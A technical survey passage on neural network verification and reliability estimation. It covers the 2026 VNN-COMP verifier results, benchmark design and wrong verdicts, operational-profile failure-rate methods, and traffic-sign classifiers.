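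The simplest bounds are intervals. Since a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 3, the margin is at least 0 − 2 + 0.25 = −1.75. This bound is negative, so it does not prove that the margin is positive. The calculation combines the lowest value of b, which occurs only when x ≤ −1, with the highest value of a, which occurs only when x = 2.

Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps x in the formula. It encloses the bent graph of each ReLU between straight lines, much as Wong and Kolter did with their triangles. Over this range a is never more than (x + 2)/2, the line joining the two ends of its graph. For b, any line s(x + 1) with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph. Together these give

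m ≥ s(x + 1) − (x + 2)/2 + 0.25.

With s = 1, the right-hand side is x/2 + 0.25, whose minimum is −0.75. With s = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is −0.25. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for an automatic search for the best slopes. In this example, no slope gives a better bound than −0.25, so the property is still unproved.

The verifier now splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is off or on:

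- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0. Since b is never negative, m ≥ 0.25.
- If x ≥ 0, then a = x. The input to the second neuron is at least 1, so b = x + 1 and m = (x + 1) − x + 0.25 = 1.25.

The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. The second neuron can still be on or off in the first case, but the proof does not need to split on it. Avoiding such splits makes the method practical, because n undecided neurons could produce as many as 2^n cases, and a verifier can finish only if good bounds settle most of them early. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including the conditions that define a case, such as x ≤ 0, in the calculation of the bounds.

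### The 2026 results

| Verifier | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Verdicts scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

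These are seven of the thirteen entrants. α,β-CROWN won the regular track, settling 94% of the instances, and Vibecheck came second with 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and Vibecheck beat programs that research groups had been developing for years. None of its verdicts were scored as wrong, but this means only that nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of its proofs.

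The leading teams knew some of the problems well because they had proposed them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and Bak's group proposed three, including one based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Bak is also one of the competition's general chairs. Entrants can choose settings to suit each benchmark, so an engineer with a new network and default settings may get worse results. Benchmark proposers have to supply a program that generates instances from a random seed, which makes it harder to tune a verifier to the exact instances.

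Progress since 2025 is hard to measure. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances that year, but the regular track then had only 16 benchmarks. It is fairer to compare results on a benchmark used in both years, such as the one based on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN went from settling 129 of 200 instances to 160, and NeuralSAT went from 112 to 137. But NeuralSAT's developers list the same version of its code for both years. If that is right, much of the improvement probably came from an easier set of instances. The organisers have suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

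### When a benchmark becomes too easy

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a deliberately basic verifier. It first looks for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most reduces the margin, while keeping it inside the allowed region. If that fails, it computes linear bounds, first with a simple choice of slopes and then with optimised ones. It never splits a problem into cases. If SuperSimple settles nearly every instance of a benchmark, that benchmark can no longer be used to tell which advanced verifier is better.

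SuperSimple settled 46% of all instances, but more than half of those came from safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks it settled 728 of 2,293 instances (32%). It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. So most of the counterexamples in the competition are easy to find with a standard attack, and the advanced methods are useful mainly for proofs.

On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances, so a better method could settle only one more. On a benchmark of networks trained on digits, house numbers and photographs, it settled 147 instances, close to the best entrants' 152. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, but this is weak evidence that the benchmark is much harder. Its proposers had removed every instance that basic bound propagation could prove, so the result was almost inevitable.

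The aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu has become much easier for verification tools. Its 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took seconds, others took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

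Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen responded to this problem with Relusplitter, a program that turns an old instance into a harder one with the same answer. It exploits the fact that verifiers need to split only on unstable neurons, those that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. A neuron whose input z is always positive is stable, since its output is simply z. But z is also equal to

t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)

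for any number t. If t lies within the range of z, a designer can use this formula to replace one stable neuron with two unstable ones without changing what the network computes. Relusplitter adds unstable neurons throughout a network in this general way.

The 2026 version had 120 instances, made by adding neurons to older benchmarks that included ACAS Xu and digit classifiers. The added neurons separated the weaker verifiers from the stronger ones. SuperSimple settled 52 instances and PyRAT 94, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 120.

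Kaulen built Challenging Certified Training from earlier tests of α,β-CROWN on six provably robust photograph classifiers. He grouped the instances from those tests by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and sampled from each group. Of the 60 he chose, α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 18 within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as each of the other two, but no proofs.

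Verifiers can still improve on this benchmark, and its networks are the kind that someone might want to use. However, its selection method complicates the comparison between verifiers. The 18 unsettled instances count against α,β-CROWN, but it can by definition settle the other 42 given enough time, and other verifiers may not be able to.

### Problems with planted answers

Edoardo Manino designed SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic formulas with known answers. Each formula has 2 to 100 true-or-false variables and consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, then turned each into a network with one hidden layer.

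The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or q or not r" is false only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, which a single neuron can detect by computing ReLU(r − p − q). With one such neuron per clause, the first output can be 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, so two more neurons per variable make the second output positive whenever that happens. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, and such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

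Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, gave the right answer for all 100 formulas in 2026. The benchmark has also exposed errors in SobolBox, which answered 10 formulas correctly and 33 incorrectly in 2025. The 2026 version of SobolBox used a separate search for problems of this kind that never reports a proof. It found 49 of the 50 counterexamples and made no errors.

SAT ReLU is limited as a test because its networks look nothing like image classifiers. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, comes closer by using two networks with standard layers. It plants counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A designer can do this by first choosing an input, then training the network to give a wrong answer there and to withstand attacks from other starting points nearby. A verifier that returns a proof for such an instance has a bug, even if no other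 verifier can find the counterexample.

The planted counterexamples were well hidden. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN gave only one wrong verdict all year, and it was on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. Without the resulting 150-point penalty, it would have placed first there.

Exhaustive testing can also establish the right answer if the problem is small enough. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks. Its developers know the correct verdict for each program in advance, either from how they built it or from testing every input. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs to a function of one 32-bit number,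 but two such numbers have more than 10^19 combinations, which is too many to test. These tests run the actual code, so their results include the rounding errors that many verifiers ignore.

For an ordinary network trained on photographs, nobody knows in advance whether a property holds. The network has too many possible inputs to test them all, and nobody designed its behavior around each image. The only way to find out whether the property holds is to run a verifier or find a counterexample, so the answer depends on the tools under test. A designer could retrain the network to plant a counterexample, but would then know the answer only for the altered network. Real data therefore cannot replace artificial problems for testing verifiers against known answers.

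### Wrong verdicts and their causes

The competition counts all wrong verdicts together, although some are much more serious than others. A false proof could lead an engineer to accept an unsafe network. A counterexample that fails the organisers' check is less harmful, since anyone can find the mistake by running the network once, and the property may be false anyway.

At least some of Agate's 955 wrong verdicts were of the less harmful kind. Its developer, David Shriver, traced the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made the counterexamples invalid.

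Ladner and colleagues do not explain the 94 wrong verdicts from NeuralSAT or the 58 from nnenum. SafeNLP accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's and 54 of nnenum's. In 2025 neither program had any wrong verdicts on safeNLP under the strict scoring, and NeuralSAT's code apparently has not changed since. However, the check on counterexamples has changed and no longer allows the input to lie even slightly outside the permitted region. The most likely explanation is that NeuralSAT produced inputs that rounding had pushed just outside this region.

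Other figures fit this explanation. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 safeNLP properties that hold, so at least 58 of its 86 penalties concern properties that are false. For those, it may well have given the right verdict with a faulty counterexample. The explanation is less certain for nnenum, whose developers did change the program between the two competitions. It also may not account for NeuralSAT's other eight wrong verdicts, on SoundnessBench, where a false proof is just as plausible.

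The count can also miss errors. One benchmark tests two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, at a radius of 1/255. Its proposers removed nearly every instance for which an attack could find a counterexample. A program called ACT got credit for proving all 200 of the remaining properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and nobody found a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. Its results call for caution because, on the benchmark of sheared digits, it gave a wrong verdict on seven of the eight instances with a counterexample.

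In 2025, NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark under the strict scoring, with 190 proofs out of 200. But with a small tolerance for rounding, at least 19 of those proofs clashed with counterexamples. This may be because one of NNV's methods uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives a guarantee only with a certain probability.

The organisers are considering using the known answers to score benchmarks such as SAT ReLU. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would be a considerable improvement for a safety case, because an assessor would have to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

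### MetaRoom: proofs for tiny camera movements

Even a correct proof on a solved benchmark may guarantee very little. MetaRoom covers indoor robots whose networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 kinds of object. The task is to verify that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly forwards or backwards, or turns slightly. These camera movements have a clearer physical meaning than changing every pixel by up to ε.

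Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, started from a dense 3D point cloud of a room. They used it to calculate what the camera would see across a small range of positions, and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. The network has to give the same label to every image whose pixels all stay within those limits.

In 2026 three verifiers settled 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. PyRAT had settled all 100 the year before. But the instances cover camera movements of only around 0.01 millimetres and turns of around 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second with a 30-frame-per-second camera moves over 3,000 times as far between frames. Covering one metre of its approach to one object would take about 50,000 of these proofs.

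Part of the difficulty is that the benchmark describes a camera movement by setting separate limits on each pixel. When a real camera moves, all the pixels change together, so the limits allow many images that the camera could never take. At the edge of an object, a pixel can switch from the object's colour to the background's, so a larger movement soon allows so many impossible images that a proof is unlikely to succeed. Any counterexample may also be an image that no camera position produces. A verifier could avoid these problems by treating the camera's position as the input, much as the generator for sheared digits takes the amount of shear. It would then have to analyse both the network and the calculation that turns a position into an image.

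## Estimating failure rates, from points in a plane to a mobile robot

A safety case needs an estimate of how often a network will be wrong in use, and some idea of how far to trust that estimate. A proof that the network's output stays the same when a camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre doesn't provide this estimate. A team based at the University of Liverpool developed a method that combines ordinary testing with measurements of local robustness. They tried it on a series of testbeds, starting with points in a square and ending with a wheeled robot.

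### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a network classifies 10,000 test images without an error, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.0003. To claim a rate below one in a million, the engineer needs three million correctly labelled images, and the network must classify every one correctly. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

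These figures are valid only if the tests are independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 10,000 images in under six minutes, but a network that recognises a sign in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that consecutive images from a taxiing aircraft are correlated. Pai calculates that estimating a network's miss rate for runway signs to within 0.012, with 99.9% confidence, would take 26,393 independent images.

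Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate the lowest confidence in a self-driving car's safety monitor that a failure-free record can justify, given what an assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, this confidence keeps rising with every success. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, it rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy, as in a month of fine weather.

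They also calculate how many more correct decisions the monitor needs to restore 95% confidence after one failure. If the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor needs roughly 10 trillion more when the calculation treats false alarms and missed dangers as separate kinds of failure, but only about a thousandth as many when the calculation combines them.

### Weighting failures by use

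Test inputs also have to follow the operational profile, which assigns each possible input x a probability Op(x) of being the next one. The failure rate, written λ, is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong:

λ = the sum of Op(x) over every x that the network misclassifies.

The same network can therefore have different failure rates for different users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a language model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks the easier kind nine times out of ten would get about 87% correct answers, compared with about 59% for someone with the opposite mix.

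Developers often don't know the profile when they train a network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, note that training sets usually contain similar numbers of examples from each class so that the network learns them all, although some classes may be far more common in use. They also explain why finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a system much more reliable. In some conventional programs, about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear, so fixing them would barely change the failure rate. However, λ counts every failure equally, regardless of severity, so a rare failure may still deserve attention if it could kill someone.

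### A sum over small cells

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the Liverpool team proposed dividing the input space into m small cells. For each cell they estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in it, and λᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. The overall rate is

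λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

For example, suppose three cells have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and misclassification rates of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The overall rate is 0 + 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012. A plain average of the three rates would be 0.037, about three times too high, because it gives the worst cell as much weight as the most common one.

The first testbed came from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company. It consists of points in a square with sides of length 1, each belonging to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to train a classifier and then put an upper limit on the chance that it misclassifies the next point.

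Each cell needs a single correct label, so it must be too small to contain points of both classes. The two closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, measured by the larger of their two coordinate differences. Zhao and colleagues therefore used squares with sides of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

They estimated the operational profile from the data by kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a smooth bump and adds the bumps up into a surface. A cell's probability is the height of the surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area. To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew new datasets at random from the original one and recalculated the surface.

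To estimate a cell's misclassification rate, they ran the network on random points inside the cell and counted the errors. If the cell contained a data point, they treated that point's label as correct for the whole cell. If it contained none, they used whichever label the network gave most often. If it contained data points from both classes, they assigned it the worst possible rate, 1.

### Results for points in a plane

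The team also created two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense. The table shows their results for all three.

| Points in a square | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimated failure rate | Reported 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse artificial data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense artificial data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

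Weighting raises the average from 0.0030 to 0.0049 in the Siemens data, because the two classes meet near the middle of the square, where points are common and the network makes most of its errors. In the sparse data, points are spread more evenly, so weighting makes little difference.

However, all three estimates are lower than the test error, and for the sparse data the gap is almost tenfold. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If they do, the share of test points that the network misclassifies is already an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two numbers should differ only by chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks being robust, which therefore doesn't explain it satisfactorily.

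A more likely cause is the way the method labels empty cells. If the network misclassifies every point in an empty cell, the majority vote selects the wrong label and the cell's estimated failure rate is zero. With two classes, the estimated rate for an empty cell can never exceed 0.5. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a network that performs very poorly in some regions. They suggest asking people to label those regions, but someone would first have to find them.

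Such votes can be misleading. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero (2020) treated 39,500 MNIST images of handwritten digits as unlabelled and let three networks vote on the correct answers. The network under test was right about 96% of the time, but the vote put its accuracy at 98.5% or slightly higher, which hid well over half of its errors. Zhao and colleagues rely on the votes of a single network, so their method is even less likely to expose a mistake. Guerriero also tried a set of automatic rules, which put the accuracy at 92% to 93%. An underestimate is safer, but some of the rules relied on knowing whether each digit was below 5, which a tester without labels would not know.

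The upper bounds in the table also look too close to the estimates. Under the published formula, each bound should be the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, but the figures match the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance. If 0.000004 is the variance for the Siemens data, the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088. The column headed "variance" may instead contain standard deviations, in which case the bounds are right. Either way, the bound is less than half the test error.

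### From cells to images

This approach cannot work directly on images because splitting each pixel's range in an MNIST digit into only two parts would produce 2^784 cells, about 10^236. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used 8 numbers for each digit and 16 for each photograph in CIFAR-10.

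They then divided this compressed space into cells and estimated the profile there. Even this space had too many cells, so they evaluated only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. For each cell they generated images and measured how often the network failed when random noise changed the pixels. At the reported speeds, evaluating the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

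Leaving out cells limits how low a failure rate the method can show. Zhao and colleagues suggest covering, for example, 99% of the profile and assigning the remaining cells a failure rate of 1. That would add 0.01 to the estimate, which would then be too high to support a claim of one failure in a thousand.

In a longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the team drew images at random from the dataset instead of ranking cells. They compressed and reconstructed each image, then measured the failure rate in a region around the reconstruction, with a radius of 0.3 per pixel for digits and 0.1 for photographs. The result was the average of these failure rates, weighted by each image's estimated probability density in the compressed space.

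Failures within a region can be far too rare to find by plain random sampling. The team used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a very unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. It first finds the noisy images that bring the network closest to an error, such as the worst tenth, then generates variations on these and again keeps the worst tenth. If it takes eighteen such rounds to reach an error, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the eighteenth power, or 10^−18.

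The next table compares the estimates from the two papers. Adversarial training means training on deliberately altered images.

| Network | Test error | Estimate by Zhao and colleagues | Estimate by Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | – | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.2344 | 0.3152 |
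| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | – | 0.0968 |

The two estimates for the ordinary MNIST network differ by a factor of 77, although its test error was the same in both papers. The network made 235 errors on 10,000 images, a test error of 0.0235, so its failure rate on digits like these is roughly between 2.1% and 2.7%. The later estimate is one-fiftieth of the test error. Even a perfect score on all 10,000 images would not have justified an estimate as low as 0.00018 for the adversarially trained network, which made 212 errors.

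Dong and colleagues attribute the low MNIST figures to a very uneven operational profile, but their weighting seems to count the profile twice. In the plane, the cells cover the square evenly, so cells where inputs are more frequent need larger weights. But images drawn at random from the dataset already include more of the common kinds, so weighting them by density favours those kinds again.

In the three-cell example, a sample of 100 images that follows the profile would contain 70, 20 and 10 from the three cells. The plain average of their failure rates is 0.012, which is correct. Also weighting each image by 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1 lowers the average to 0.0026. The effect is small when the profile is nearly flat, as Dong and colleagues found it to be for CIFAR-10. The reconstructions may lower the MNIST estimate further, since an autoencoder tends to smooth away the oddities that make a badly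 written digit hard to read.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on unaltered photographs but cut the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. An engineer who relied on the estimate would therefore choose the network that is worse at recognising ordinary photographs. That choice makes sense only if the noise in the test resembles what the camera will produce.

### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

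Dong and colleagues next applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. The vehicle had to follow a route through a water tank, recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and then dock. Dong and colleagues collected the training images in a different, larger simulated pool so that the network could not memorise the tank.

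They began with the whole vehicle and asked how a wrong label could cause harm. If the network misclassifies a pipe, the route-planning software may steer the vehicle too close to it. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, connects the probability of such an event to the network's failure rate. In principle, an engineer can work backwards from an acceptable risk of collision to an acceptable rate of misclassification.

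The team could not complete this calculation because nobody had set an acceptable level of risk. They proposed using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but found little or no data on it, so they had no required value to compare with their estimate for the vehicle. Pai does start from a safety target, for an aircraft, and derives a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image for runway signs.

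The vehicle used YOLOv3, a detector that can report several objects in one image, but the method needs a single correct label for each region. Dong and colleagues therefore removed images with more than one label from the dataset. They mention that a tester could instead use the label of the largest or most important object, but then errors on other objects would not count. A detector may be most likely to fail when several objects are close together.

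They also divided detection into four functions: naming an object, locating it, noticing it in time and tracking it afterwards. They estimated a failure rate only for naming, so the estimate does not cover a vehicle that recognises a pipe correctly but misjudges where it is. They counted one image per object, taken when the object first came into view, which made the images more nearly independent.

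The physical testbed was a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false detections, from 0.988 to 0.801 on test images and from 0.988 to 0.814 on training images. The score for the crossing sign hardly changed, while the score for the one-way sign fell from 0.990 to 0.520.

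Adversarial training had lowered the score much less on the underwater vehicle, from 0.917 to 0.854, and had improved the estimated failure rate. Dong and colleagues concluded that the ground robot's loss of ordinary accuracy was large enough to threaten reliability. On MNIST, adversarial training had slightly reduced the test error.

Dong and colleagues did not compare either vehicle's estimate with the number of mistakes it made on actual missions. Their closest check used a tool with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. The cell-based estimate agreed with a plain count over 100,000 random samples. This suggests that the method computes the intended sum correctly when there are few inputs, but the check did not test whether an autoencoder can represent the images a robot will see.

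### Testing the other assumptions

The method assumes that a gap separates the classes, so that a small enough cell has only one correct label. For the points in a plane, the measured gap was 0.0044 for the sparse data and 0.0020 for the dense data. If two classes touch, the measured gap will keep shrinking as more data arrive, and the number of cells will keep growing. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the gap again as labelled data accumulate, so an estimate made before deployment may need to be redone.

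For digits, half the smallest distance between differently labelled images is 0.369, so the researchers chose a radius of 0.3. This guarantees only that the regions contain no existing image of another class. The human study of altered digits showed that the label can change within that radius, so the assumption of one label per region is false. The error probably has little effect on the estimate, because random noise almost never turns a 3 into a 5.

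A bigger problem is the assumption that every image within a region is equally likely. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of an error around one MNIST digit was 5.85 × 10^−19, even though an attack found a misclassified version at a distance of 0.3151, just outside the region. That estimate applies to independent random noise at all 784 pixels. Rain, glare and motion blur change many pixels together, and could make an error far more likely. Dong and colleagues accept that the distribution within a region should reflect natural variations such as lighting, and say that a safety case would have to justify using a uniform one.

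The dataset must also follow the operational profile, but the team's own account of balanced training sets suggests that it often won't. They point out that the profile can be estimated from unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones, and updated while the system is running. This is useful for a robot that records video all day, but less so before the first deployment, when there are no recordings yet.

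The last group of assumptions concerns uncertainty. In the plane, the method treats the errors in all cell probabilities and failure rates as independent, so they largely cancel out. If 100 equally weighted cells have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their total is about 10 times that size, but if all the errors are in the same direction, it is about 100 times that size. The smooth bumps in the Siemens example had a standard deviation of 0.2, the width of 50 cells, so one unusual data point shifts the probabilities of thousands of neighbouring cells together. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the calculated one.

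For images, Dong and colleagues count only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of images and ignore errors in the weights and in the individual failure rates. This is hard to defend for MNIST, where a few images with large weights can dominate the result.

Testing extra samples around each image does not avoid the 3/n limit either. Trying 1,000 noisy versions of each of 10,000 digits produces ten million tests, but they are not independent. They provide a lot of evidence about noise around those digits and very little about a style of handwriting missing from the dataset.

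### Uncertain profiles and missing labels

Recent work has applied the weighting to language models, with task types in place of cells. One example is *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), whose evaluation produced the GPT-4o scores quoted earlier. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, the profiles in that evaluation were illustrative, not measured from real use, so the problem of finding the true profile remains for language models.

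*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies teams of AI agents, deals with this difficulty by working with a range of profiles instead of a single one. It uses a record of past inputs and adds a small number s of imaginary ones, which could belong to any category. If mₖ of M recorded inputs fall in category k, the standard version of this approach puts the category's probability between

mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s).

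For the three cells from earlier, with s = 2 and a record of 100 inputs split 70, 20 and 10, the overall failure rate lies between 0.0118 and 0.0137. With ten inputs, split 7, 2 and 1, the range widens to 0.010 to 0.027. An assessor can use the upper end. The calculation accounts for uncertainty from a short record, but not for a later change in how people use the system.

Nobody can normally observe the correct answer for each radar echo while a detector is in use. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) therefore tries to estimate the error rate from the trained detector, its training data and the unlabelled echoes. Testers can measure the accuracy of such an estimator only in conditions where they have labels.

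## Traffic signs and runway signs: recognising one object at a time

Dong and colleagues' ground robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Researchers who want a test that is harder than digits and more clearly linked to safety often use the much larger German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. It contains 51,839 photographs of road signs in 43 classes, from speed limits to warnings about wild animals.

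*Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) describes the dataset, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, ranging in size from 25 by 25 pixels to 243 by 225. Each class has between 210 and 2,250 images. Shade, faded colours and awkward angles make some signs hard to recognise even for people, who named 98.84% of the test signs correctly. In 2012 a combination of 25 convolutional networks scored 99.46%, or about 70 errors on the test set compared with nearly 150 for people. Recognising clean German signs has therefore been close to a solved problem for more than a decade, and researchers now use the dataset mainly to study other things, such as robustness.

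### What cropping removes

To read a traffic sign, a system has to find the sign and put a box around it, then name it. The German dataset covers only the second step, because its images are already cropped from street scenes. A classifier trained on it never has to detect a small sign behind a branch, reject an advertisement that looks like a sign, or determine whether a speed limit applies to the car's own lane. Like most digit classifiers, it also has no output for "none of these". If a detector found 90% of the signs and the classifier named 99% of those correctly, the car would correctly read about 89% of the signs it passed.

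The training images are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from 1,307 series of 29 or 30 pictures, each series taken as a car approached one sign (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*). Neighbouring pictures in a series are nearly identical. If the images are split at random, views of the same physical signs are used both to train the network and to check it, which makes the network look better than it is. Groß and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by series.

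### Networks with weights of plus or minus one

Postovan and Erașcu wanted a sign classifier small enough for cheap, low-power computers in vehicles. They used binarised networks, in which nearly every weight is −1 or +1 and so takes up one bit instead of 32. The network that did best on German signs has about 1.8 million parameters and takes up 226 kilobytes, around one thirtieth of what it would need with 32-bit weights.

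Binarisation also changes the neurons, which makes verification harder. A ReLU neuron's output changes gradually, but a binarised neuron outputs −1 for any negative input and +1 otherwise. Suppose a verifier has calculated that a neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A ReLU neuron's output must then lie between 0 and 0.01, but a binarised neuron could output either −1 or +1, and this much larger uncertainty passes to the next layer.

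The standard attack follows the slope of the network's output, but a step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so the slope gives no direction. Developers get around the same problem in training by leaving out the step function when they calculate slopes, and an attacker can do the same.

If every value in the network were binary, a verifier could translate the whole verification problem into a true-or-false formula and use a standard logic solver. Researchers did this in 2018 for digit-recognition networks without convolutional layers. It is harder with traffic signs because binarising the image drastically reduced accuracy, so the first layer still receives ordinary pixel values.

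Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, turned three of their networks into a benchmark for VNN-COMP. For each network, they chose three German test images at random and set five perturbation radii for each: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. This gives 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any instance in 2026 or in 2023. The tools gave no wrong verdicts on this benchmark in 2026, compared with nine in 2023. Because wrong verdicts were penalised, Marabou came first in 2023 with 18 counterexamples and one wrong verdict, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 39 counterexamples and three wrong verdicts.

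The 36 counterexamples are weaker evidence than 36 independent ones would be, because the five instances for each image overlap. Any counterexample at radius 5, for example, is also one at radii 10 and 15. Judging by the running times, the published results list each image's radii in ascending order. If so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all nine image-and-network pairs at radius 5, for eight at radius 3 and for one at radius 1. It found 34 of the 36 counterexamples in less than six seconds each.

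A change of 5 steps is about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. Specially trained digit networks are provably robust to changes five times as large on over 98% of test images. But Postovan and Erașcu trained their networks for accuracy and small size, not for robustness, so the comparison doesn't show that binarised networks are inherently fragile. The benchmark also can't show how well verifiers prove robustness for such networks. Nine instances are still undecided, and some or all of those properties may be false too.

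### From German roads to Belgian and Chinese ones

Postovan and Erașcu trained their networks only on German signs but also tested them on photographs from Belgium and China. The table shows four of the networks, the first two of which are in the VNN-COMP benchmark.

| Image size and neurons in the dense layer | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64, 1,024 neurons | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
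| 48 × 48, 256 neurons | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
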